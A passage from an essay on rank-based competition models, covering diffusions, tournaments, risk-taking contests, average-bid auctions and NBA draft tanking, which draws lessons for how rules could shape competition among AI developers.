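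1 / [2δ(1 − j/N)].

For five players and δ = 1, the formula gives these averages.

| Gap | Average speed of the players below it | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th place | 1 | 0.625 |
| 4th to 3rd place | 1/2 | 0.833 |
| 3rd to 2nd place | 1/3 | 1.25 |
| 2nd to 1st place | 1/4 | 2.5 |

The gap between first and second place is the widest on average, four times as wide as the gap between fourth and fifth. The push always goes to the last player. When that player falls behind, the whole push goes to closing the gap above it, but when the leader gets ahead, the four chasing players move at an average of only a quarter of that speed. The leader's gap makes up almost half of the average distance of 5.2 from first place to last.

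None of the five players in this model is rewarded for leading or is better than the others. Over a long time, each spends a fifth of its time in first place. The lead is below 0.26 for a tenth of the time and above 5.8 for another tenth. A larger gap between the first and second AI developers than between the second and third is therefore not good evidence that first place brings faster growth.

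A rule that helps the last player keeps the field together, but how close together depends on luck, the strength of the push and the number of players. If the standard deviation of luck doubles while the push stays the same, every average gap becomes four times as wide. With ten players and the same push, the average lead doubles to 5, and the distance from first to last rises to 14.1. If the push grows in proportion to the number of players, the average lead stays the same however many there are.

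### Five players under each rule

Pal and Pitman also worked out when a small field stays together if every rank has its own speed. Wherever the ranking is split, the players below the split must be faster on average than those above it. If this fails for even one split, the distance between first and last grows without limit.

This test uses five players to check whether the results for first-wins, middle-wins and last-wins hold only with many players. Each contest draws three players at random, and there are five contests per unit of time. The speeds below come from counting the contests that each rank wins. Luck adds random motion of equal size at every rank.

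| Rule | Speeds from last place to first | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| First-wins | 0, 0, 0.5, 1.5, 3 | The top three pull away from one another and from the bottom two |
| Middle-wins | 0, 1.5, 2, 1.5, 0 | One player drops behind and four stay together at a speed of 1.25 |
| Last-wins | 3, 1.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | All five stay together at a speed of 1 |

All three patterns still hold when there are five players and luck plays a part, though the tier sizes change a little. Under middle-wins, the upper tier contains four of the five players, compared with three quarters of a very large field. Under last-wins, the average gaps from bottom to top are 0.25, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.5, so the widest is again at the top.

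A field can also stay together when its leader is faster than its closest rivals. Suppose the speeds from last place to first are 2.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. The leader is faster than the players in second, third and fourth place, but the four players behind it average 1.025, because whichever of them is last moves at 2.6. The leader therefore can't pull away permanently, although its average lead is 5 units. Whether a field stays together depends on the speeds of all the players, including those at the bottom.

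These calculations assume that luck is equally strong at every rank. Jourdain and Reygner report that the gaps still have independent exponential distributions when the variance of luck rises or falls by equal steps from one rank to the next.

### When a ranking settles for good

The Atlas model has steady gaps and a changing order, while first-wins has growing gaps and an order that freezes. *Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes* (Analytis, Gelastopoulos and Stojic, 2019) gives conditions under which the order freezes for any finite number of players. In its model, average gains depend on the current ranking and can also depend on the player. The gains can be of any size as long as their variance is finite, and several players can gain at once.

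The ranking settles with certainty if, in every pair of players, the one ahead gains more on average. It also settles if this holds only when the better player is ahead, provided that the better player has some chance of taking the lead from a tie.

To see why, consider a player that gains more on average than its rival whenever it is ahead. Each time it takes the lead, it has at least some fixed chance of never losing it. If that minimum is 10%, the probability that it loses the lead 50 times is at most 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. So the order of the pair can't keep changing forever, and because there are finitely many pairs, the whole ranking eventually settles.

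Analytis and colleagues also show that an order can last only if each player gains more on average under it than every player ranked below, except that two players who always move identically can stay level. Under middle-wins or last-wins, the leader gains nothing while someone below it gains, so no order can last. This confirms for small fields that the ranking keeps changing under these rules.

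More than one order may be able to last, and a weaker player can finish on top. Analytis and colleagues apply their result to websites that rank links by past clicks. Suppose 50% of users who look at link A click on it, and 40% of those who look at link B click on it. Suppose also that 90% of users look at the top link and 50% look at the second. Either order can become permanent, because whichever link is on top gets more clicks. With A on top, 45% of users click on A and 20% on B. With B on top, 36% click on B and 25% on A.

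If 80% of users look at the second link instead, B on top would get 36% and A 40%, so A would eventually overtake B. The weaker link can stay on top for good only if the advantage of the top place is greater than the difference in quality. A is 1.25 times as good as B, and the top place brings 1.8 times as many views in the first case but only 1.125 times as many in the second. How much we can learn about the quality of AI developers from a settled ranking therefore depends on how much a high rank helps them, if it helps them at all.

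Analytis and colleagues suggest that companies and universities might show the same feedback, because a high place in a status ranking attracts good applicants, who then help to maintain it. But one can't tell from their result how soon a ranking settles. If each new leader has a small chance of keeping the lead for good, the lead can change many times before that happens.

### What needs a large field

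Pal and Pitman's test and the results of Analytis and colleagues apply without modification to five or ten players. The boundary at p = 1/2 between a field that stays together and one that spreads out also applies, at least when there is no decline. For any number of players, speed rises in equal steps from last place to first if p is above 1/2 and falls in equal steps if p is below 1/2.

The exact sizes of the classes and the smooth shapes of the travelling waves appear only with many more players. In a field of five, a lower class can't contain 37% of the players. *Weak and strong error analysis for mean-field rank based particle approximations* (2019) proves that, over a fixed period and with luck that is the same at every rank, the error from treating a field of N players as infinite shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. At this rate, the error is about 300 times as large for ten players as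 for a million.

An approximation that is good over a fixed period can still fail in the long run. Reygner (2014), in *Chaoticity of the stationary distribution of rank-based interacting diffusions*, notes that the usual results on large fields are not uniform in time, so they don't by themselves connect the long-run behaviour of a finite field to that of an infinite one. Stolyar (2023), in *A particle system with mean-field interaction*, made this connection for the model with random jumps. Under slightly stronger conditions on the jump sizes, the average spread stays below a fixed bound however many players there are, and the long-run pattern approaches the travelling wave as the field grows. But the theorem applies only to "sufficiently large" fields and gives no minimum size. For the model in which speed depends on distance from the average, Balázs and colleagues solved some two-player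 cases exactly but could not solve the three-player case.

An infinite field can also behave in ways that no finite field does. In an Atlas model with infinitely many players above the last one, Pal and Pitman found a steady pattern in which every gap averages 1/(2δ), and they conjectured that it was the only one. Sarantsev and Tsai disproved this by finding infinitely many others. They also found steady gaps in infinite fields where no player is pushed, and even where the last player is pushed backwards, because the players above it are packed more and more densely, which keeps the field together. With only five players, the same backward push would leave the last player behind for good.

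## Effort and risk when contestants try to be first or to avoid being last

Unlike the models discussed so far, the economists' models allow a rule to change the field only through the effort and risk that contestants choose. Most of this work compares winner-take-all contests, in which only the best performer gets a prize, with loser-gets-nothing contests, in which all but the worst performer get the same prize. A loser-gets-nothing contest is nearly the opposite of last-wins, in which only the lowest-ranked player gains.

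### What determines effort

In a tournament, each contestant's output is the sum of skill, effort and luck, and prizes depend on how the outputs rank. Lazear and Rosen analysed two contestants who start out alike and exert effort by investing in their skills. Each contestant's output is μ + ε, where μ is the investment and ε is luck, which averages zero. Investing costs C(μ), and each extra unit costs more than the one before. The winner gets W₁ and the loser gets W₂.

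A little more investment changes the result only if the contest is nearly tied. When both contestants invest the same amount, they nearly tie if they have nearly the same luck. Let g(0) be the probability density of a zero difference in luck. An extra unit of investment raises the chance of winning at a rate of g(0), so contestants invest up to the point where

C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂) × g(0).

The left side is the cost of the last unit of investment, and the right side is the return from that unit. The prizes affect effort only through the gap between them, so raising both by the same amount makes the contest more attractive to enter but leaves effort unchanged.

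Suppose that investing μ costs μ²/2, the prizes differ by 4 and each contestant's luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Then g(0) is 0.28 and both contestants invest 1.13. Doubling the prize gap doubles the investment. Doubling the standard deviation of luck halves it because, as Lazear and Rosen explain in their working paper, a given investment then raises the chance of winning by less. But a pair of investments can be stable only if there is enough luck. With none, the contestant who invests slightly more is certain to win, so each wants to invest slightly more than the other.

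Identical contestants invest the same amount, so each wins half the time and luck alone decides who wins. Changing the prizes raises or lowers everyone's output by the same amount, so the spread of outputs depends only on luck. In the example, the standard deviation of output is 1 whether the prize gap is 4 or 8. In economists' models, the rule affects the spread only if contestants differ in strength or choose their own risk.

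### When contestants differ in strength

When there are only two contestants, they work equally hard even if one is stronger. Extra effort helps when the two are about to tie, and both face the same chance of a near-tie. Giebe and Gürtler (2024), in *Player strength and effort in contests*, show that with three or more contestants, the stronger ones work harder in a winner-take-all contest, while the weaker ones work harder in a loser-gets-nothing contest.

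To see why, suppose a strong contestant A and a weak contestant B compete with a third contestant, C, and A and B start with equal effort. A little more effort by A is as likely to take A past B as the same increase by B is to take B past A, so their incentives differ only in what they gain by passing C. In a winner-take-all contest, passing C wins the prize only for someone who is already ahead of the other rival. A is ahead of B more often than the reverse, so A has more to gain. In a loser-gets-nothing contest, anyone ahead of one rival already has a prize, so passing C helps only someone who is behind the other rival. B is in that position more often and therefore has more to gain.

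In Giebe and Gürtler's numerical examples, three contestants have random skills that average 2, 1 and 0.67. From the strongest to the weakest, their efforts are 0.148, 0.133 and 0.107 under winner-take-all, and 0.195, 0.308 and 0.339 under loser-gets-nothing. Prizes total 2 in both contests, but the cost of effort is twice as high in the winner-take-all example. The table below recalculates that example with the lower cost, so that only the prizes differ.

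| Average output | Strongest | Middle | Weakest | Gap from strongest to weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill alone | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| With winner-take-all effort | 2.30 | 1.27 | 0.86 | 1.43 |
| With loser-gets-nothing effort | 2.20 | 1.31 | 1.01 | 1.19 |

Competing for first place widens the gap by 8%, and competing to avoid last place narrows it by 11%. Both changes are in the direction one would expect from the physics models, but they are modest and happen only once, whereas the gaps under first-wins grow without limit. If effort left lasting skill behind, repeated contests might keep widening the gap in the first case and narrowing it in the second. But contestants who foresaw this might choose differently, and a model of a single contest can't show how.

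Giebe and Gürtler call contestant A stronger than B only if, for any skill level, A's skill tends to be higher than B's when both are above that level and also when both are below it. If A only has a higher average skill, the result can fail. In one example, a contestant with an average skill of 0.52 puts in less effort than two rivals who average 0.50 and whose skills vary less, even though the contest is winner-take-all.

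The source of a contestant's strength also matters. In most earlier models, strong contestants had lower costs or valued the prize more, and they always worked harder. Giebe and Gürtler's strong contestants have a head start, so they can ease off. An AI developer could be strong in either way. One with a better model to build on has a head start, while one with cheaper computing power gets more research for each dollar and may outwork its rivals under both rules.

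Between the two extremes, a contestant in the middle can work hardest. In Giebe and Gürtler's example, four contestants compete for two equal prizes, and their efforts, from strongest to weakest, are 0.180, 0.278, 0.312 and 0.301. The third-strongest works hardest, since the strongest is fairly safe and the weakest has less chance of a prize.

At least for one-off contests, Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, found no robust theoretical basis for the common claim that inequality among contestants makes everyone try less because the favourite feels safe and the others give up. In one large class of models, inequality can raise total effort as well as lower it.

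### When contestants choose their own risk

Two developers with equal budgets can take very different risks if one improves a proven design and the other tries an untested one. In *Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024), contestants can choose any distribution of performance with a fixed average and no values below zero. A contestant can therefore raise its chance of an outstanding result only by accepting a higher chance of poor ones.

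In equilibrium, identical contestants all choose the same distribution, and the expected prize rises in a straight line with performance. If the line curved upwards somewhere, contestants could do better by replacing a middling result with a gamble between a higher and a lower one, and if it curved downwards, by taking the middling result instead of the gamble. They cannot all aim for the same score, because anyone who aimed slightly higher would beat all the others.

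This is enough to work out the case of three contestants whose performance averages 1. Let F(x) be the probability that a contestant scores below x. In a winner-take-all contest, a score of x wins if both rivals score lower, which has probability F². The straight line starts at zero, and it passes through 1/3 at the average score of 1, because three identical contestants each win a third of the time. So F² = x/3, and

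F = (x/3)^(1/2) for x up to 3.

In a loser-gets-nothing contest, a score of x wins a prize unless both rivals score higher, so the probability is 1 − (1 − F)². Two contestants in three get a prize, so the line is now 2x/3, and

F = 1 − (1 − 2x/3)^(1/2) for x up to 1.5.

The standard deviation of a contestant's score is 0.89 under winner-take-all and 0.45 under loser-gets-nothing. Under winner-take-all, a contestant scores below 0.19 a quarter of the time and above 2 in 18% of contests. Under loser-gets-nothing, a contestant scores below 0.66 a quarter of the time and never above 1.5.

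| Contest | First | Second | Third | Standard deviation of one contestant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 1.80 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Loser-gets-nothing | 1.35 | 1.05 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Switching from loser-gets-nothing to winner-take-all doubles the average gap between first and last, from 0.75 to 1.5, although the contestants are identical and their average performance stays the same. Fang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of contestants, winner-take-all disperses performance the most and loser-gets-nothing the least among all sets of prizes in which a better rank never earns a smaller prize. With ten contestants, the standard deviation of performance is 2.06 under winner-take-all and 0.23 under loser-gets-nothing.

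Adding entrants without adding prizes also increases risk-taking. Risk-taking depends on how unequal the prizes are after subtracting the lowest one from each, so a transfer from the best performer to the worst can increase it. For example, changing four prizes from 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 1.75, 2, 3 and 3.25 makes them more equal, but contestants take more risk because they lose less by coming last.

### Why the physics formula reappears

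The winner-take-all formula is the same one Ben-Naim and colleagues found for long-run winning rates when three players meet and first place wins. Both models contain F², the probability of beating two randomly chosen opponents. In the physics model, a player's winning rate is x = 3F². In the economists' model, gambling must be no better for a contestant than playing safe, which gives F² = x/3, the same equation rearranged.

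They also agree for other prizes. If each contest in the physics model gave half a win to each of the top two players, winning rates would follow the loser-gets-nothing formula, with a standard deviation of 0.45. The players would still drift apart for ever, but half as fast as under first-wins. The agreement holds as long as a better rank never earns less than a worse one and last place earns nothing. It fails under middle-wins and last-wins, where a contestant could gain by scoring lower.

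But F means different things in the two models. In the physics model, it is the share of players with a winning rate below x, and each player keeps the same rate throughout. In the economists' model, it is the chance that a contestant scores below x in one contest, and every contestant draws a new score in the next. After 100 units of time, the standard deviation of total wins in the physics model is about 89. After 100 independent contests in the economists' model, the standard deviation of a contestant's total score is only about 9, because good and bad results largely cancel out.

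A single set of results from AI developers could therefore fit either account, but results from repeated rounds are more informative. If higher rank leads to faster growth, the order should persist, but if the spread comes from gambling, a developer's place in one round should not predict its place in the next.

### A laboratory test of risk-taking

Fang and colleagues tested their theory on 336 students at Wuhan University in early 2023. Each student built a distribution by placing 100 markers, each representing a 1% chance, on scores from 0 to 50. The markers' scores could total at most 900, which kept the average at 9 or below. The computer then drew a score from each student's distribution and awarded the prizes. Students played 20 rounds in fixed groups under one of seven sets of prizes.

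| Prizes, from worst to best | Predicted standard deviation | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 370 (winner-take-all) | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| 10, 30, 90, 270 | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| 10, 70, 130, 190 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| 10, 100, 140, 150 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 10, 130, 130, 130 (loser-gets-nothing) | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| 10, 370 (two players) | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| 10, 10, 10, 370, 370, 370 (six players) | 6.8 | 6.0 |

The five groups of four came out in the predicted order, although two of the differences between neighbouring sets of prizes were not statistically significant. Adding two more losers to the two-player contest raised the standard deviation from 6.2 to 9.2, also as predicted.

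Tripling the two-player contest, so that three of six players win, leaves everyone's chances at one in two, but in theory it should increase the spread of scores. In a large group, the score needed to finish in the top half is easy to foresee, so contestants should avoid scores around the average and aim either just high enough or at zero. The observed spread was instead slightly smaller in the larger contest, though the difference wasn't significant. Students did place fewer markers near the average in the larger contest, as the theory implies. But they also placed only 3.5% of their markers above 18, the highest score the theory allows in these contests, compared with 7% in the two-player contest. Fang and colleagues think these extreme choices may have hidden the effect.

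The results also count against some older, simpler models that allow only symmetric risks. In these models, contestants take as much risk as they can when fewer than half of them win, and none when more than half do. The students' standard deviation under winner-take-all was 9.2, about half of the highest possible value of 19, and under loser-gets-nothing it was well above zero.

### A laboratory test of effort

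People often put in different amounts of effort in contests where identical contestants should all put in the same. Dutcher, Balafoutas and colleagues (2015), in *Strive to be First or Avoid Being Last*, had 216 students in Innsbruck compete in groups of three or six. In each of 20 rounds, a student chose an effort level, paid a cost that rose ever more steeply with effort, and had a random number between −44 and 44 added to that level. Some groups had a single top prize (132, 44 and 44 in groups of three), some a single bottom prize (103, 103 and 15), and some both (117, 73 and 29).

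Dutcher and colleagues set these amounts so that the standard theory predicts the same effort, about 73, in every version. They could do this because many sets of prizes produce the same effort among identical contestants who don't mind risk. Any differences between the versions therefore had to come from how people respond to being first or last.

Contestants made the least effort when there was only a top prize. In groups of three, average effort was about 8 points higher with a bottom prize and 10 points higher with both, and these two versions didn't differ significantly. In groups of six, it was 11 points higher with a bottom prize and 20 points higher with both, so the combination clearly produced the most effort.

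For the spread of capability, the variation in effort matters more than the average. With a single top prize, students tended to choose either low or high effort. In groups of six, many chose an effort between 1 and 10, and many others chose between 81 and 90. With a single bottom prize, most choices lay near the middle, and effort varied least. So winner-take-all can create a gap between identical contestants through effort alone, because some compete hard for the prize and others give up.

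This split also reduced efficiency, which Dutcher and colleagues measured as effort minus its cost. The maximum was about 60 in groups of six. The average was 14 with only a top prize, 31 with both prizes and 37 with only a bottom prize.

Part of the explanation may be that contestants lose less from mistakes when there is only a top prize. A student who chooses too little effort then loses little on average, because the chance of winning was already low. With a bottom prize, the losses from too little effort grow quickly. A model in which people make mistakes more often when they lose less from them correctly predicted that a top prize would bring the lowest and most variable effort, but it did not predict that combining the prizes would work best.

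Students also raised their effort after coming last and lowered it after coming first. Where both prizes existed, coming last had the stronger effect. In groups of six, those who had been last increased their effort by 16 points more than those who had finished in between, while those who had been first reduced theirs by a statistically insignificant 3 points. Such reactions narrow the gaps between contestants, which is the opposite of the feedback under first-wins.

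However, this evidence is weaker than it looks. Students who came last had often chosen an unusually low effort, so many would have chosen a higher one next time anyway. The groups also changed every round and nobody carried a lead forward, so a student could get back to the top by picking a larger number. An AI developer that has fallen behind also has to make up the lost ground.

### Whether unequal prizes draw out more effort

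In the two-player tournament, a wider prize gap always increases effort. When three or more contestants compete for shares of a fixed sum, a larger first prize leaves less for the others, and its effect on effort is not obvious. Fang, Noe and Strack (2020), in *Turning Up the Heat*, found that more unequal prizes, larger contests and additional entrants always discourage effort. Drugov and Ryvkin (2018), in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails*, found that a single top prize often draws out the most effort.

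The main difference between them is luck. *Turning up the heat* (Strack, 2017) states in its abstract that the discouraging result assumes identical contestants who know everything about one another and bear the cost of their effort whether or not they win. That cost rises ever more steeply as effort increases. There is no outside luck, so whoever works hardest wins. Contestants vary their efforts at random because rivals could always slightly exceed a predictable effort.

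Suppose that three such contestants compete for prizes worth 3 in total, with nothing for last place, and that an effort of e costs e². Competition uses up the whole value of the prizes, so each contestant bears an average cost of 1 under either rule. Under winner-take-all, efforts are spread evenly between 0 and 1.73 and average 0.87. Under loser-gets-nothing, they vary less and average 0.96. Because cost rises faster than effort, contestants whose effort varies more exert less effort on average for the same average cost.

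In the model of Drugov and Ryvkin, everyone puts in the same steady effort and outside luck determines the order. Extra effort matters most where neighbouring ranks are close together. If luck has light tails, as in a bell curve, extreme results are rare and the top contestants are close enough for a little more effort to win first place. If luck has heavy tails, the leader is often so far ahead that extra effort by the others would not win first place, but the contestants near the bottom are still close together, so a prize for everyone but the last draws out more effort.

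The prize scheme that draws the most effort depends on the failure rate, which is the probability density of luck at a given level divided by the chance of reaching at least that level. If the failure rate rises with the level, winner-take-all draws the most effort. If it falls, as it does for power laws, loser-gets-nothing does. If it is constant, as it is for the exponential distribution, the division of the prizes makes no difference as long as last place gets nothing. Drugov and Ryvkin count innovation and creative work among the fields with heavy tails. If AI progress depends on rare, very large breakthroughs, a single prize for the leader may be a poor way to motivate developers.

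Contestants in both models care only about their average winnings. Akerlof and Holden (2010), in *The nature of tournaments*, studied contestants who dislike risk and found that the best prize scheme often punishes the worst performers more than it rewards the top ones. But a lower limit on what the loser can receive shifts the balance back towards rewards at the top. Such a limit probably applies to companies, since investors can't lose more than they put in.

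Fang, Ke and colleagues extend their model to let contestants choose both their effort and their risk. Each contestant first chooses an average performance, unseen by rivals, and then a distribution of scores around it. If the prizes total 3 and average performance is 1, a score of 3 guarantees the prize of 3 under winner-take-all, and a score of 1.5 guarantees the prize of 1.5 when only the loser gets nothing. An extra point of average performance is worth 1 under either rule, so contestants make the same effort.

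The next table compares the two rules for three identical contestants. Under both rules, the total prize money is the same, last place wins nothing, and an effort of e costs e². Where luck is outside the contestants' control, a steady effort is stable only if there is enough luck.

| Source of uncertainty | Effort under winner-take-all, as a multiple of effort under loser-gets-nothing |
|---|---|
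| None from outside; the hardest worker wins | 0.90 |
| Outside luck, symmetric (such as a bell curve) | 2 |
| Outside luck, exponential | 1 |
| Outside luck, power law (the chance of exceeding x is 1/x) | 0.67 |
| Risk that contestants choose themselves | 1 |

Total effort therefore does not reliably predict the spread. When contestants are identical and luck is outside their control, winner-take-all may double effort or cut it by a third without changing the gaps between them. Winner-take-all doubles those gaps when contestants choose their own risk, even though effort stays the same.

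## What happens when the middle or the last place is paid

In the economists' contests so far, a better rank never earned less than a worse one, so nobody had a reason to score lower. Middle-wins and last-wins rules can give them one. Suppose three developers can score 50, 57 and 58, and a sponsor pays whoever comes last. The developer with 58 can leave out its best work and submit a model that scores 49. The one with 50 then has to go below 49, and so on until all three score zero and the sponsor draws lots. A penalty for last place has the opposite effect, because each developer tries to stay ahead of at least one other.

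The players in the physics model cannot choose how hard to try. When the last place is paid, they stay level because the weakest keep gaining. Contestants who choose their own output also end up level, but only because nobody is trying. A small spread would therefore not show that paying the last place had helped the weakest.

### A prize for the middle

Suppose three contestants each choose a score, the middle one wins, and a lottery settles ties. If two of them choose 40, the third should also choose 40, since any other score would be the highest or the lowest. The same holds if they choose 4 or 80. The prize rewards contestants for matching each other, but it doesn't determine how high they score. *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests* leaves out prizes that fall as rank improves, partly because such prizes can make contestants bunch at the same level or leave a contest with no equilibrium.

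A prize for moderation can still be useful when contestants would otherwise gamble. In the earlier two-player tournament, the prizes differ by 4, each contestant's luck has a standard deviation of 1, and both invest 1.13 at a cost of 0.64. If one of them instead invests nothing and raises its standard deviation to 10 at no cost, it still wins 46% of the time, so it gives up 0.18 in expected prize money to save 0.64. Both contestants have this incentive, and Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, found that the only equilibrium combines excessive risk with little effort.

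Hvide's remedy is to give the highest prize to the contestant with the "most moderate" output. With two contestants, this requires a benchmark. If the prize goes to whoever comes closest to 3, for example, the gambler's chance of winning falls from 46% to 14%, because most of its results are far above or below 3. A contestant who invests 1.13 usually falls short of 3, so working a little harder still brings it closer. Hvide found that an equilibrium with low risk and high effort is then possible, and suggested that this could explain workplace norms that seem to promote mediocrity.

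The organiser needs to know roughly what output is good but attainable, because contestants gain nothing by exceeding the benchmark. It must also prefer steady results to an occasional breakthrough. *Choosing your own luck* adds that Hvide's result depends on assumptions that limit which risks contestants can take.

People also gamble less than the theory predicts. *Grind or Gamble?* (Andersson, Holm and Wengström, 2016) describes an experiment by Nieken in which pairs of contestants first chose high or low risk and then chose their effort. Those who chose high risk worked less, as Hvide's theory implies, but even after 27 rounds about half still chose low risk.

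### Contracts for the bid near the average

Some governments award contracts for roads and buildings to a bidder near the middle. In an average-bid auction, firms offer discounts on the highest price the buyer will pay, and a discount near the average wins. The rule is meant to avoid bids that seem unrealistically low. *Detecting Bidders Groups in Collusive Auctions* (Conley and Decarolis, 2016) studied such auctions for roadworks in northern Italy.

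The Italian rule sets aside the highest and lowest tenth of the discounts and averages the rest. It then averages the remaining discounts that are above that first average. The highest discount below the second average wins. If 50 firms offer 1%, 2% and so on up to 50%, the two averages are 25.5% and 35.5%, so the firm offering 35% wins. In a first-price auction, the firm offering 50% would win.

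Conley and Decarolis show that if each firm could make only one bid, the only equilibrium would be for every firm to offer no discount. If a single firm offered a discount, it would be too far above the average discount to win.

But a group of firms can move the average. If a group adds ten bids of 50% to the 50 bids in the example, the winning discount rises from 35% to 42%, and the group can aim another bid at the new threshold. Since the law allows one bid per firm, the extra bids must come from a cartel or from companies set up to submit them. In 2008, a Turin court ruled that eight cartels, with 95 member firms, had rigged the city's roadworks auctions. Conley and Decarolis used 276 of those auctions to check their statistical tests for coordinated bidding. They then applied the tests to 802 average-bid auctions elsewhere in the north and estimated that coordinating groups affected at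 least 30% of them.

| | Average-bid auctions | First-price auctions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of auctions | 802 | 232 |
| Average number of bidders | 51 | 7 |
| Average winning discount | 13% | 29% |
| Average standard deviation of discounts within an auction | 2.9 points | 6.6 points |
| Average gap between the winning and next-highest discounts | 0.2 points | 5.1 points |

Bids were less than half as spread out when the rule rewarded the middle as they were in first-price auctions. Part of the difference may be due to who was bidding, since firms in the first-price auctions had more capital and were closer to the work. Collusion under the middle-bid rule probably saved the buyers money, because rival groups of firms pushed discounts above the zero that Conley and Decarolis predict for firms acting alone.

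Firms that submitted similar bids were not always equally efficient. After authorities switched some contracts to first-price auctions, 774 firms left the market. Conley and Decarolis attribute this partly to inefficient firms that could no longer compete and partly to companies whose extra bids had become useless. Their tests had detected groups that included 159 of the 774 firms. Galavotti, Moretti and Valbonesi (2014), in *Sophisticated Bidders in Beauty-Contest Auctions*, found that how well a firm had bid in the past predicted how it would bid in later average-bid auctions. Firms could therefore do well by guessing rivals' bids accurately. A prize for the median AI developer would likewise reward knowing what rivals were about to release.

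### Softening failure or punishing it

An organiser can help the last-placed contestant by moving some money from the first prize to the last, while still keeping the last prize the smallest. Nobody then wants to come last, but contestants may gamble more because they lose less by failing, as in the earlier example from Fang and colleagues.

Suppose four prizes are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4. The money left to compete for is the amount above the lowest prize. Moving 0.75 from the best prize to the worst makes the prizes more equal, but it also raises the top two ranks' share of that money from 83% to 92%.

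The next table applies the formula from Fang and colleagues to identical contestants whose performance averages 1.

| Prizes, from worst to best | Standard deviation of one contestant's score |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.58 |
| 1.75, 2, 3, 3.25 | 0.64 |
| 2, 2, 2, 4 | 1.13 |
| 0, 2, 2, 4 | 0.52 |
| 0, 0, 2, 4 | 0.82 |
| 0, 0, 0, 4 | 1.13 |

Moving money from the best to the worst raises the standard deviation by about 10%. In the lower four rows, a penalty of 2 for last place alone cuts the standard deviation from 1.13 to 0.52. But extending the penalty to the second-worst rank raises it to 0.82, and including the third-worst returns it to 1.13. When a middling result no longer earns anything, contestants have less reason to play safe. A regulator that wanted developers to take fewer risks would therefore do better to penalise only the worst performer than the whole bottom half.

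Gilpatric (2009), in *Risk Taking in Contests and the Role of Carrots and Sticks*, recommends a penalty for coming last alongside a prize for coming first. A riskier strategy makes both first and last place more likely, so the penalty offsets the temptation to gamble for the prize. An organiser who uses both can control effort and risk separately. Gilpatric assumes at least three contestants, and also assumes that extra risk is costly, whereas Hvide treats it as free. Extra risk may be costly for a developer that has to search for an unusual design.

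Andersson and colleagues tested these ideas on 237 people in Copenhagen, who competed in groups of three for prizes totalling 360 Danish crowns. Participants could pay to raise their average score by up to 30 points, and to widen the range of luck around that average by up to 30 points in each direction.

| Prizes, from worst to best | Effort: predicted | Effort: observed | Added risk: predicted | Added risk: observed |
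|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 360 | 30 | 17.5 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 0, 180, 180 | 18 | 17.1 | 0 | 3.8 |
| 30, 120, 210 | 18 | 17.3 | 0 | 4.8 |
| 90, 120, 150 | 6 | 13.8 | 0 | 3.9 |

Participants added about 30% less risk under loser-gets-nothing than under winner-take-all, and their effort did not fall significantly. They responded less strongly than the theory predicted, since they kept buying risk even where it lost them money on average. The participants who worked hardest also tended to buy the most risk, so an organiser that excluded gamblers might lose its most productive contestants.

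### Losing on purpose

North American sports leagues have something close to a last-wins rule. In a reverse-order draft, the teams with the worst records choose new players first, which is meant to make them stronger. *Losing to win* (Taylor and Trogdon, 2002) used changes to the draft rules in the NBA, the main US basketball league, to test whether teams lose deliberately.

Baylor University's *Are NBA Teams 'Losing to Win?'* describes results for three seasons. In 1983–84, worse records brought better picks. Teams that could no longer reach the playoffs, the knockout stage for the best teams, were about two and a half times as likely to lose a game as playoff-bound teams. This estimate accounts for home advantage and the quality of both teams. The next season, the league gave all seven non-playoff teams an equal chance of the first pick, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.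 By 1989–90, worse teams again had better odds of the first pick, and eliminated teams were more than twice as likely to lose.

Three seasons is a small sample, but the losing stopped and resumed along with the incentive. Low morale among eliminated teams can't easily explain that pattern, because they had as much reason to be discouraged in 1984–85.

The problem persists. In the 2025–26 season, a record five teams won fewer than 18% of their games after the mid-season break, according to WCCB Charlotte's *NBA’s board of governors passes anti-tanking changes to draft lottery* (2026). In May 2026, the NBA approved new odds for the next three seasons, giving each of the three worst teams a 5.4% chance of the first pick and each of the next seven an 8.1% chance. This is a form of middle-wins, because the best odds go to teams between the very bottom and the playoffs. Scientific American's *Tanking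 is ruining NBA basketball. Can math save it?* warns that the worst teams will be more likely to stay the worst, much as a lower tier falls behind in the physics model.

The league can't solve this by adjusting the odds. Munro and Banchio proved in *A No-Tanking Draft Allocation Policy* that any lottery based on final standings gives some team a reason to lose unless it treats all non-playoff teams equally. Zytnick proved in *Trade the pick* that the incentive disappears altogether only when help for weak teams is based on information that the season's results can't affect. Zytnick would make every team trade away its own first-round pick before the season. A team expected to be weak would still receive something valuable for its pick, but it would gain nothing by losing afterwards.

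Highley, Duncan and Volkov (2026) propose another solution in *Carry-Over Lottery Allocation*. Each team that misses the playoffs would receive 1,000 lottery tickets, however many games it lost. Unsuccessful tickets would carry over to later years, and a team would give up tickets after winning a top pick or doing well in the playoffs. Persistently weak teams would build up better odds, but an extra defeat would bring no extra tickets. The scheme relies on teams preferring the playoffs to the lottery. Highley and colleagues accept that this preference may not hold when an exceptional group of players enters the draft, and would then open the lottery to some playoff teams.

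It is also unclear how much drafts help weak teams. Berri (2018) concludes that they often don't bring the promised improvement in American football or basketball. Football teams generally overvalue high picks, and a quarterback's place in the draft doesn't appear to predict his later performance. If so, a reverse-order draft can encourage losing without doing much to close the gaps between teams.

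### Helping the last while the first keeps its prize

Helping weaker contestants doesn't always make losing attractive. Basketball teams that can still reach the playoffs usually want to win, because a playoff place is worth more to them than a better draft pick. The teams with an incentive to lose are those that can no longer reach the playoffs. A handicap gives lower-ranked contestants extra resources but leaves the prize for first place intact. It doesn't encourage losing as long as every contestant would give up more by dropping a rank than it would gain in help.

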